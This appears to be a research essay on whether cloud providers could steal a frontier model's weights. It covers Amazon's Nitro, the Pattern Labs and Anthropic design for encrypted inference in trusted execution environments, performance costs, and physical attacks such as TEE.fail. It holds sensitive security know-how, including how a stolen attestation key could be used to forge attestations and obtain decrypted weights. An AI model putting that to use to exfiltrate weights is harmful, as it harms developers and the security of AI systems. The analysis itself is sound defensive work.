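Amazon still has to maintain these machines. Its engineers do so through a fixed set of commands. Each command is logged and requires engineers to prove who they are and to have permission. None of the commands returns the contents of a customer's memory, and none saves a crashed server's memory for analysis. The approval systems at Microsoft and CoreWeave restrict this kind of access, whereas Amazon has tried to remove it, even for its most senior administrators.

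Amazon hired the security firm NCC Group to check the Nitro System's design, and the firm published its findings in 2023. It examined specific claims, including that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative command can reach customers' content, and that employees cannot install code directly on a host, because hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service. NCC Group found, as a matter of design, "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims".

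The review is real evidence, because the claims were specific enough to be proven wrong and a reputable firm publicly endorsed the result. But it covered only the architecture, so it shows that the design is sound, not that every server in every data centre follows it. Amazon has also had several years to change the system since then.

Amazon makes the same promise in its service terms, which state that its personnel have no technical means of reading or copying customers' content on Nitro machines. The contract covers more than the review in one respect, because it binds Amazon as a company. If an executive had engineers build such a means, Amazon would be in breach, though a customer could sue only after discovering the breach.

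### What Nitro leaves to trust

NCC Group examined whether Amazon's *employees* can get at customers' data. Amazon itself designs the cards, writes the hypervisor, signs each new version and sends it to the servers.

If Amazon decided to read one customer's memory, its engineers could write a version of the hypervisor that copies memory to another machine, sign it with the usual key and install it on a few servers. The servers would accept it because the signature is genuine. No employee would have logged in to a host or bypassed the deployment service, and the servers would be running only signed software, as Amazon claims. In this respect Nitro resembles very good two-party control among Amazon's own employees.

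The customer has no independent way to detect this. Amazon can provide signed statements about which code a machine is running, but for Nitro, Amazon itself vouches for the signatures, so the statements can't settle a customer's suspicions about Amazon.

Nitro nevertheless makes the theft harder to organise. The thieves would need someone who understands the hypervisor, someone to approve the change, access to the signing key, and the silence of whoever monitors the servers for unexpected software. Amazon does not publish how many people that involves, but a single corrupt administrator would presumably not be enough, and anyone involved could report the theft.

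The claims that NCC Group reviewed concern logins, commands and software, not physical attacks such as probing the server's circuit board. One of Habryka's main points was that the weights have to be in plaintext somewhere while the model runs, and that a long history of attacks shows what unlimited access to the hardware makes possible. Researchers have since strengthened that point by using physical access to defeat even hardware built to resist its owner. A design that keeps administrators out gives limited protection if an executive can have the machine taken to a laboratory.

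Bedrock, the service through which Amazon itself sells access to Claude, is a further complication. Nitro protects whoever rents a machine from whoever operates it. Anthropic gets that protection when it rents Amazon's servers and runs its own service on them. On Bedrock, Amazon's own team runs the service, so Amazon is both tenant and operator. Amazon has since designed a newer inference engine for Bedrock, called Mantle, to keep operators out of that layer too. This leaves individual employees fewer ways to reach the weights, but Amazon still controls the software.

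Nitro is also only Amazon's system. The commenter cited it as an example of what any competent provider does, but it isn't evidence of what other providers do. In a postscript, Habryka said his understanding was that Microsoft's data-centre security was substantially worse than Amazon's or Google's, and he suspected that less capable attackers could reach Claude's weights there. He stressed that he was not confident of this, and he gave no technical evidence for it. Microsoft's use of digital escorts does show that at least one large provider has still maintained sensitive systems by having people paste commands into them.

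One sceptic in the wider discussion thought that Habryka had the burden of proof backwards. The sceptic argued that cloud companies seldom offer arrangements in which the customer need not trust them at all, but compensate with other controls. The same companies run classified computing for the US government, so they presumably know how to guard against their own staff. The sceptic asked which of these controls Habryka expected to fail. Habryka replied that, as far as he knew, Claude ran in ordinary data centres as well as classified ones. He had never spoken to anyone in computer security who thought that memory in an ordinary data centre was safe from the executives in charge of it, and he offered to bet at two to one that an independent expert would agree with him.

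That is only hearsay, but he seems to be right about the company. Even strict controls on staff work on behalf of management. Nitro makes the third step of his argument doubtful for an Amazon employee acting alone, since neither a badge nor a high rank provides a way to read memory. If the company gives the order, the third and fourth steps both still hold.

### Would a host try?

Habryka gave two numbers, both of which he presented as guesses. He thought it about 50 per cent likely that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of this kind of work. He put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6 per cent. If the three companies are equally likely to do so and decide independently, that comes to roughly 2 per cent each:

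1 − 0.94^(1/3) ≈ 0.02

The 6 per cent is an estimate of the chance that at least one company would decide to try within a year, not that it would succeed. If that chance stayed the same for five years, the chance that at least one company decided to try in that time would be 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27 per cent. Nobody has data to check either guess, and a successful theft might never be discovered.

Karnofsky found the scenario puzzling. He did not think these companies had teams assigned to steal from their partners with executive approval, or that executives would be likely to accept such a plan, at least until AI was far more capable than in 2025. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected more strongly in a Twitter exchange with Habryka. He argued that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and could send executives to prison and permanently damage the company. He put the chance that Microsoft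 had a team attacking its own domestic customers at about zero.

Habryka's answer was that companies have committed crimes for less. His comparison was with Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, a fraud that became public in 2015. He also described a situation in which theft might pay. Suppose that having the best AI model is worth 30 per cent of a company's market value, that stealing a rival's weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent. The expected gain is then:

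0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

or 3 per cent of the company's value. The expected loss is the chance of getting caught times the damage if that happens, so the theft pays as long as the damage stays below:

0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30

or 30 per cent of the company's value. Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third in the first two trading days after its fraud became known. On Habryka's own figures, a scandal of that size would make the theft a slightly losing bet. He had in fact said that it did not look like a good one at the time, only that it could become one within months.

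The result depends heavily on the chance of discovery. If that chance is 30 per cent instead of 10, the theft is profitable only if the damage stays below 10 per cent of the company's value, and a cloud provider caught stealing from its customers would probably lose more than that. Nitro makes discovery more likely, even when the thief is the company that owns it, because more people would have to take part. Any of them could reveal the theft after leaving the company, which would be harder to prevent than it would be to alter the logs.

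Market value is also a poor guide to what executives would risk, because shareholders would receive most of the gain while the people who gave the order would go to prison. The hosts also have reasons to want Anthropic to do well. Amazon and Google are large investors in it, and Microsoft agreed to invest as part of the partnership announced on the day of Habryka's post. Each also earns money whenever a customer uses Claude on its cloud.

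A host that stole Claude's weights would also have trouble using them openly, because somebody would recognise a copy sold under another name before long. The host could study the copy in private to learn how Anthropic had built it, or train its own model on the copy's output, which would be harder to detect. But then the researchers doing that work would have to keep the secret, as well as the people who carried out the theft.

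Hodak was probably too confident when he put the chance at about zero, because many large companies have done profitable, illegal things that their lawyers would have advised against. The deterrents are still strong, and 6 per cent a year seems high for the models of 2025. But how well the deterrents work depends on what a stolen model is worth, and both Habryka and Karnofsky expected the temptation to grow as models became more capable.

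## Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design for inference the host cannot read

Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about whether a host would ever try to steal Claude's weights. In June 2025, five months before their exchange, Pattern Labs and Anthropic had published a design meant to make that question matter less. The developer encrypts the weights before they reach the host, and the key goes only to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine the host is not supposed to be able to read. The paper is a reference design for others to build from, and Anthropic does not say in it that Claude runs this way.

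### What a trusted execution environment does

A TEE removes one region of memory from the control of the operating system and the hypervisor. The processor blocks outside attempts to read that region. Software could not do this reliably, because whoever controls the layer beneath it could switch the protection off.

The processor also encrypts the region's contents before sending them to the memory chips and decrypts them when they return. The key stays inside the processor, so the host's software can read only ciphertext. The protected region may hold a single program, as in Intel's SGX, or an entire virtual machine, as in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to use for complex AI software. But a developer that protects a whole virtual machine must trust everything in it, including a full operating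 system.

A host could easily get around these protections by running debugging tools on a program that handles weights. The tools can pause the program, inspect its data and count its operations, so a TEE disables breakpoints, traces and performance counters.

The developer, who may be on another continent, still has to find out whether the weights are going to a real TEE with the right program in it. A dishonest host could run an ordinary server and claim that it was protected. The hardware therefore measures the software as it starts, using a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to reproduce with different data. In simplified form, starting from a fixed value m₀:

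m₁ = H(m₀, firmware)

m₂ = H(m₁, operating system)

m₃ = H(m₂, loading program)

Because each value goes into the next, changing a single byte of the firmware also changes m₃. The hardware signs the result with a private key that should never leave the hardware, and this signed statement is called an attestation. The manufacturer provides a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a genuine chip measured exactly this software.

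An attestation is only as trustworthy as whoever vouches for the signing key. On Nitro machines, Amazon vouches for the key and is also the host. For TDX, Intel vouches for it and is a separate company from the host. A valid attestation shows which code is running but doesn't show that the code is safe.

### Extending the protection to a GPU

Large models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator. A GPU is separate from the main processor, so the weights have to move between the two, and the GPU has its own memory and debugging features.

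One solution is to build a TEE into the GPU. In the simplest version, only the GPU can decrypt the weights, and the main processor forwards data it cannot read. In another version, which NVIDIA uses, a second TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them across. According to NVIDIA, the GPU checks its firmware as it starts, opens an encrypted session with the driver inside the processor's TEE, and signs a report of its own measurements.

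Once the weights arrive, the GPU holds them in plaintext. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's protected GPUs use a firewall to guard their memory against outside access but do not encrypt it. Leaving the memory unencrypted lets the GPU compute at nearly full speed.

An accelerator without its own TEE can instead be attached to the TEE on the main processor. The hardware can allow only that TEE to communicate with the accelerator, or the developer can treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight", because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Someone with a probe on that connection might read them.

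Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of their design, although the largest models need many accelerators at once. NVIDIA's B200, a GPU of its Blackwell generation, has 183 gigabytes of usable memory according to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Eight of them hold:

8 × 183 = 1,464 gigabytes

DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model would not fit at one byte per parameter, and at half a byte it would still need at least five GPUs.

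For Hopper, its previous generation of GPUs, NVIDIA offers a mode in which one customer takes all eight GPUs in a machine and the links between them are treated as private. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic on these links, so several customers can share a machine. But Yin and Wang point out that on the B300, another Blackwell GPU, the host still runs the program that sets up the switches between GPUs, and attestation does not cover that program. Encryption should limit what the host could learn by misdirecting the traffic, but customers cannot check where their traffic goes.

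### How the weights reach the protected area

The 2025 design brings the weights into the TEE in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. A key management service, which holds a second key, encrypts the data key. Both encrypted items can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The host starts a loading program inside the TEE and passes it the encrypted weights. The program can communicate with the outside only through one fixed channel, which the host operates.
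3. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware includes the public key in the attestation, and the program sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key service.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with those the developer has approved. If they match, it decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the program's public key.
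5. The program recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and starts inference. On NVIDIA's hardware, this includes encrypting the weights once more for their journey to the GPU.

All of these messages pass through the host, which can delay or delete them but cannot read the data key, because the private key never leaves the TEE. The signed attestation must include the public key. If the program sent the two separately, the host could attach its own public key to a genuine attestation and receive a data key that it could decrypt.

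The same technique can hide users' prompts from the host, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this as a separate choice. A developer that wants to protect only its weights can let the host decrypt the prompts and pass them in.

The design protects only the copy of the weights that the host runs. The developer's own systems still hold a copy from training, which somebody could steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy once the encrypted one is ready, or training the model inside a TEE. Most developers will presumably want to keep a copy for further work, and they still need two-party control to protect it.

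### Where to keep the key

The key service can run in three places, and the choice determines whether the design protects against the host as a company.

The most convenient place to keep the data key is the host's own key service, which often supports attestation already. The developer sets a rule that only a TEE with the approved measurements may decrypt the key. But the host's own software enforces that rule, so the host can bypass it and decrypt the weights it already stores, without attacking the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this placement breaks the assurance the system is meant to provide. Keeping the key there still helps against a rogue technician who can read a server's memory but has no access to the key service.

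The developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, so that the host has the encrypted weights but cannot change the rule. The developer then has the difficult work of guarding the keys, securing a connection over the internet, and writing software that checks attestations correctly. A mistake in that software could let a malicious program pass as the approved one. The key service can also run on a second cloud provider's machine. That provider could reach the key, but to get the weights it would have to steal the encrypted file or cooperate with the first host.

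The third place is inside the TEE, where the key service generates the key and the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. It is awkward in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key. The developer can keep a TEE running at all times with the key in its encrypted memory, but if that TEE fails, the stored weights could become unreadable.

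Wherever the key service runs, somebody can edit the list of approved measurements and so can in effect decrypt the model by approving a program that leaks it. Two-party control over the list is therefore very useful. When the developer runs the key service, both approvers work for the developer, and the host does not control the machine that enforces their decision.

Old entries on the list are also dangerous. After the developer replaces a flawed loading program, the old version still has a valid measurement. A host could start it, obtain the weights through the normal procedure and exploit the flaw, so the developer has to remove the old measurement promptly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every decryption and, for very risky models, disconnecting the key service except when a server needs to load the weights.

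### Why outsiders must be able to check the loading program

The loading program has to decrypt the weights, and a few extra lines of code would let it send them elsewhere. Attestation would not reveal this if the extra lines were in the approved version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the source code open to everyone with something at stake, so that the developer can check it for leaks of weights and the host can check it for leaks of customers' data. They see little harm in disclosure, because the program is a general loader that should contain none of the developer's secrets.

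Reading the source code is not enough, because a computer runs the compiled program, and whoever compiles it can add code. If the host builds the program, the developer cannot be sure that it matches the source code the developer read. An intruder in the build system could also add code without either company knowing.

A reproducible build solves this, because the same source code always yields a file that is identical down to the last bit. The host builds the program and publishes it, then the developer builds it separately and compares the two. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the code to packaging the image that the TEE loads, because one timestamp in the package would change the fingerprint. If the builds can't be made identical, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source code, but this is slower and less certain.

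The loading program also relies on much code that neither company wrote, such as the operating system, Python and the libraries that run the model. A flaw in any of it could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs. But developers update their inference software often, and each update to code inside the TEE produces a new measurement that someone should review before approving it. Reviewers face the same temptation to approve quickly as they do with access requests.

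### What the protection costs

Few developers would use the protection if it made inference much slower. Measured losses in throughput, the amount of text a machine produces per second, range from undetectable to more than a third.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gave early figures for three open models run on single GPUs with the protection on and off. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich compared GPUs with Intel's processors, and *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a server that repeatedly swaps models. The Blackwell figures come from Yin and Wang and from Asad and Grunseid.

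| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 (Hopper) | Llama 3.1 8B, one request at a time | 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 3.1 70B, compressed, one request at a time | None measurable |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language models, various loads | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several models swapped in and out | 31–41% |
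| Yin and Wang | B300 (Blackwell) | GPT-OSS-120B, few requests | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, busy server, default settings | 13–26% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 (Blackwell) | Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), tuned, long answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned, long answers | About 3% |
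| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned, short answers | 14% |

(Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher without protection, which is the same as a loss of 31 to 41 per cent with it.)

Yin, Wang and most of the 2024 team work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Both companies sell this kind of protection, so these researchers have an interest in low figures, though both 2026 papers also report some very unflattering ones. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once, so their results are better evidence of large effects than of small differences.

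The GPU's arithmetic accounts for almost none of the loss. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a protected B300 at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The delays arise when data or commands pass between the main processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to a B200 took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. To generate text with a model of nine billion parameters, one widely used program, vLLM, sent about 185 commands per step:

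185 × (15.7 − 3.45) ≈ 2,270 microseconds, or about 2.3 milliseconds

An unprotected step took about 4.5 milliseconds, so the extra 2.3 milliseconds reduced throughput by a third. The remedy is to record the whole sequence of commands once and let the GPU replay it. In an artificial test, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

Yin and Wang, who used a different model and a B300, attribute most of the slowdown they measured to small, frequent copies of data instead. In one test the model produced 4,522 tokens per second without protection and 3,550 with it, and changing one setting raised the protected figure to 4,104. They put the remaining slowdown at about 1 per cent, compared with an unprotected machine that uses the same setting. But an unprotected machine does not have to use that setting, and compared with the best unprotected result the slowdown is still 9 per cent.

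These fixed delays also explain why protection did not appear to slow the 70-billion-parameter Llama in 2024. That model ran at only about 2.5 tokens per second, so a few extra microseconds were negligible. This result may not hold for large models in general, because the same delay takes up a larger share of the time as GPUs get faster.

When several GPUs share a model, they exchange partial results at every layer, and encryption slows those links by 10 to 18 per cent. The exchange is heaviest while the GPUs process the prompt, so encryption slows requests with short answers more. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown from encryption and kept 94 per cent of the throughput. Training needs even more of this exchange, and encryption made it take 10 to 13 per cent longer on eight GPUs at the usual 16-bit precision.

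Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 on Intel processors without any GPU. The loss was about 5 to 11 per cent on one processor and 12 to 24 per cent when TDX spanned two.

NVIDIA's July 2026 post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims that protected workloads reach 98 per cent of unprotected performance. That is a vendor's figure, but the best results from Asad and Grunseid make it believable for carefully tuned software. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" for Rubin, the company's newest generation. This claim is too vague to check, and the measurements above cover nothing newer than Blackwell.

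They also cover only models much smaller than the largest ones, and none covers a model spread over several machines. Asad and Grunseid warn that this would be harder, because a protected GPU has to exchange data with the network through the slow encrypted route rather than directly. To serve the same users, a developer needs about 3 per cent more machines at a 3 per cent loss, but 64 per cent more at a 39 per cent loss (1 / 0.61 ≈ 1.64), which would be hard to justify for most models.

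### NVIDIA's architecture and OPAQUE's standard in 2026

NVIDIA now publishes a reference architecture for running a proprietary model on the customer's own machines. It suits companies that want to use a leading model but will not send their data to the developer's cloud. The customer takes the place of the host, and the steps follow the 2025 procedure, with encrypted weights, attestation, and a key that goes only to the approved software. NVIDIA claims the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights".

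NVIDIA is more careful in its *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the same documentation. The architecture should stop a host's administrator from reading memory, and a thief from using weights copied off a disk. NVIDIA lists several dangers that the architecture does not stop, including flaws in the inference software, a compromised administrator of the key service, and physical attack. The operator can also switch the machine off at any time.

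NVIDIA gives the decision to release keys to a separate "key-release authority". A customer who controlled that authority could release the weights to itself, just as a cloud provider could with its own key service. The developer therefore needs to run the authority or choose an operator whom the customer cannot instruct. NVIDIA is less strict about the code than Pattern Labs and Anthropic. It suggests that the parties can usually agree on signed software and its measurements without unrestricted access to each other's source code, and it leaves source review and reproducible builds to deployments that need high assurance. A deployment where the developer worries about theft by the machine's owner surely needs high assurance.

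In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for the same purpose. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, software requesting the weights must first get a single-use challenge from a key broker. Its attestation must include that challenge, the software's measurement and a key for the reply. Because each challenge works only once, nobody can reuse an old attestation. The broker also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked the chip's certificate. The developer can withdraw its permission later, but software that already has the weights in memory would presumably keep them until it restarts or has to make a new request.

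OPAQUE says that it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, and that two independent builds of its software agreed across 5,948 files. The public can check much less than this, because the test suite's 91 cases all use made-up certificates and the suite skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python process, without protected hardware. Passing the tests shows that the code follows the standard's logic, but a developer would need to test the actual machines separately to learn whether the weights are safe there.

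There is clear commercial interest in this approach, but it is harder to tell how far leading developers have adopted it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the company's technology under a headline about "Frontier Model Builders" that does not name any. OPAQUE's release is a preview for software developers. Neither is evidence that a leading company serves its best model this way.

### Whom the developer still has to trust

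A developer that runs its own key service and has checked every line of the loading program still has to trust the companies that make the chips. Intel and NVIDIA design the hardware that is supposed to keep the host out, and their certificates are the only reason to believe an attestation. If someone stole a signing key, an ordinary server could pass for a protected one, and the key service would release the weights because the signature was valid. An undiscovered flaw in a chip could have the same result even if the manufacturer is honest.

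The developer also relies on everyone who wrote code that runs inside the TEE. Reviewing the loading program reduces this dependence a good deal, but no company can review every library and driver to the same standard. When the TEE is a whole virtual machine, it contains a lot of such code, including NVIDIA's own driver.

The last dependence is on physical security. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 requires TEEs with protection against physical attacks, but NVIDIA explicitly excludes such attacks from what its architecture can stop. A developer who follows NVIDIA's instructions perfectly therefore still needs someone to keep attackers away from the server, and on a rented machine that is the host.

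## TEE.fail and what physical access does to trusted hardware

In October 2025, four months after Pattern Labs and Anthropic published their design, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed in *TEE.fail* that a server's owner can cheaply defeat the hardware that the design relies on. They attached a home-made probe to the memory of Intel and AMD servers and recovered secret keys that the processors should have hidden. With one of Intel's keys, they could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one.

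### What the researchers recovered

The probe, called an interposer, sits between a memory module and its slot and lets a second instrument record the traffic between memory and processor. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They say theirs was the first such attack on DDR5, the newer type of server memory.

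An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The host already has both, but few outsiders could get them. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, and about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. Either is short enough for the attack to be carried out during a routine repair.

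The researchers extracted the key that all of a machine's attestations depend on, using a machine with fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors. The machine was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status. Intel certifies this key, which is then used to certify the keys that sign individual attestations. Anyone who holds it can sign an attestation for any software, on any computer, under either SGX or TDX.

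The AMD result is narrower because Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys belonging to the customer's program, not the key the chip uses to sign attestations. They extracted the keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine on Zen 5 EPYC processors. AMD had added a feature that stops the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone who reads the traffic on the wires.

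WireTap and Battering RAM, published shortly before TEE.fail, worked only on the older DDR4 memory. Intel describes WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, as a passive attack that, like TEE.fail, reads encrypted traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker read and change protected data.

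### How repetition gives secrets away

These processors encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the general form:

c = P(v ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

Here v is the value, a is its address, and c is the resulting ciphertext. T turns the address into a mask, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and P is the cipher under a fixed key. Writing the same value to the same address twice therefore produces the same ciphertext.

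Suppose a program writes only zeros and ones. The ciphertexts in this table are invented:

| Write | Address | Value | Deterministic ciphertext | Randomised ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 7C | 7C |
| 2 | A | 1 | E1 | 09 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 7C | B4 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 7C | 52 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 3D | F8 |

With deterministic encryption, an observer sees 7C, E1, 7C and 7C at address A. If she knows that the program always starts with a zero, she can read all four values without the key. A zero at address B has a different ciphertext because the encryption also depends on the address. With randomised encryption, every ciphertext is different, so she learns nothing from repetition.

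Cryptographic keys are especially vulnerable to this. A program that computes a digital signature often processes its secret in small pieces, fetching one entry from a short table for each piece. An observer who recognises the encrypted entries can tell which one the program fetched, and so learns that piece of the secret. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key by observing only one signature.

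Model weights are much harder to read this way. The cipher works on blocks of 16 bytes, so at one byte per weight each block holds 16 weights and can take 256¹⁶, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, different values, too many for the observer to list and compare with a block. For a large model, the practical danger is an attacker stealing a key and using it to obtain the weights.

### What stronger memory encryption would cost

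Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, did vary the ciphertext with every write. In the formula, this means replacing T(a) with T(a, n), where n counts the writes to that address. The processor needs n again to decrypt the value, so it has to store the count and fetch it with the data. With an eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, the counters for one terabyte would fill:

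1,000 gigabytes × 8 / 64 = 125 gigabytes

Real designs can pack counters more tightly, but they still need extra space and extra time.

Integrity checks add more overhead. The processor can store a short tag with each block, computed with a secret key, and refuse a block that doesn't match its tag. An attacker could still put back an old block along with its old tag. To prevent that, the processor needs tags that cover other tags, arranged in a tree whose top never leaves the chip. If each tag covers eight items, a tree over 512 megabytes needs eight levels and a tree over a terabyte needs 12. A single read may require checking tags at several levels.

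Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the stronger protection to increase the memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. This was an understandable choice for a server chip, and large AI models need the extra memory.

Randomised encryption would defeat TEE.fail and WireTap, which depend on repetition in the encrypted traffic. Integrity checks help against Battering RAM, and Intel recommends an integrity mode on its newer processors for that purpose. But this mode leaves the repetition visible, so it would not stop an attacker who only reads the traffic.

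Programmers can protect a small secret in software. According to press coverage that a reader quoted beneath Schneier's article, the researchers suggested placing a changing eight-byte counter beside every eight bytes of data, so that no block repeats. This doubles the memory needed, which hardly matters for a key. However, every program that handles a secret would need this protection. Chuang and colleagues showed why when they attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose members share a master key inside SGX. They took a private key from Secret's own software and used it to get the master key, without using Intel's attestation key.

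### From a stolen key to the weights

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the developer's key service releases the data key that decrypts the weights only after it receives a valid attestation. A host with a stolen Intel key can forge one. The host fills in the approved loading program's measurement and its own public key, then signs the attestation with the stolen key. The signature and measurement pass the key service's checks, so the service encrypts the data key to the host's public key. The host can then decrypt the weights file, which it already stores.

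The host would get an exact copy of the model this way without touching any server that runs it. It could steal the key from a spare server in a laboratory and use it elsewhere, while the machines that serve customers kept working normally.

Most of the other safeguards in the design do not stop a host that can forge attestations. Single-use challenges don't prevent the forgery, because the host can sign a new attestation for each one. Two-party control over the list of approved programs doesn't help, because the forged attestation names a program already on the list. Reproducible builds don't help either, because the host never has to run the approved program.

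The developer's log would show that the key was released. But a host starts and restarts servers all the time, so one more request for the key may not stand out unless the developer tracks which machines should be requesting it.

### How the attack reached NVIDIA's GPUs

Chuang and colleagues passed off a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, without extracting any secret from an NVIDIA GPU.

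NVIDIA's protection depends on two attestations, one from the GPU and one from the main processor. Software on the processor checks the GPU and sends it the weights. If the processor's attestation is forged, there is no guarantee that this software exists or that the attested GPU is attached to the machine requesting the weights.

The researchers demonstrated this on dstack, a tool from Phala for running applications in protected virtual machines. They ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, without hardware protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. Weights sent to such a machine would have no hardware protection. Better security inside the GPU would not by itself fix this, because the weak point is the link between the CPU and GPU attestations.

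### What HyperTheft recovered in 2024

A year before TEE.fail, Yuan and colleagues claimed in HyperTheft to recover a model's weights from ciphertext patterns alone. The attack works, but the weights it produces differ from the victim's and usually belong to a simpler model that performs the same task with similar accuracy.

The method uses the intermediate results that a model writes to memory as it runs. Many of these results repeat, partly because a common operation in neural networks turns every negative number into zero. Yuan and colleagues used models of their own to train a separate network to turn a record of these repetitions into working weights. They did not need to query the victim model or know its structure.

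The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which reached 77 to 97 per cent accuracy on classification tasks such as telling two handwritten digits apart. On the harder task of sorting images into ten classes, copies of a simple model were only 68 to 73 per cent accurate, although a vote among 21 of them raised this to between 91 and 94 per cent. For the largest type of model tested, an image transformer, the researchers recovered only some layers and assumed that the rest were public. They also simulated data collection for the smaller models, because the existing tool did not work with AMD's latest firmware.

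None of this shows that an attacker could copy a large language model. Such a model does far more than sort images into a few classes. It also normally runs on GPUs, which keep most intermediate results in their own memory, off the connection that TEE.fail observes. HyperTheft is more of a concern for companies that run small, specialised models on protected processors. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the intermediate results to break up the repetition.

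### "Out of scope"

The chipmakers did not dispute the findings. In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the work extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, and repeated that its products are not designed to protect against physical attacks of this kind. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors, so those processors will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

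This reply is sound if the adversary is a remote intruder. Someone who breaks into the host's network may take over the operating system and the hypervisor, but can't remotely solder a probe to a memory module. The hardware also still protects against a host's administrator who works only through software. These are serious threats, and protection against them is still valuable after TEE.fail.

The reply fails when the host is the adversary. The host owns the building, employs the guards and decides which servers go to a workshop, so excluding physical attacks means assuming that the adversary will not use the access it already has. Schneier objects that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He is right about why a developer would want such hardware on a rented machine, but Intel had documented the limit as early as 2021, so a developer who read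 the technical papers could have known about it. Many users bought the hardware to avoid having to trust their cloud provider, but Chuang and colleagues tell users that they "must ensure they trust their cloud".

Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google until 2025, has defended a more modest purpose for it. The Ritual engineer quotes her as saying that eliminating the need to trust the host was always a bad goal. She thinks the hardware should make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to disclose customers' data, and that a single whistleblower could destroy a company that stole from its customers.

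The risk of whistleblowers helps restrain a large provider, but TEE.fail reduces how many people could expose a theft. A host would need only a few people to attack one spare server and someone to fetch the encrypted weights file.

### Software attacks on the same hardware in 2026

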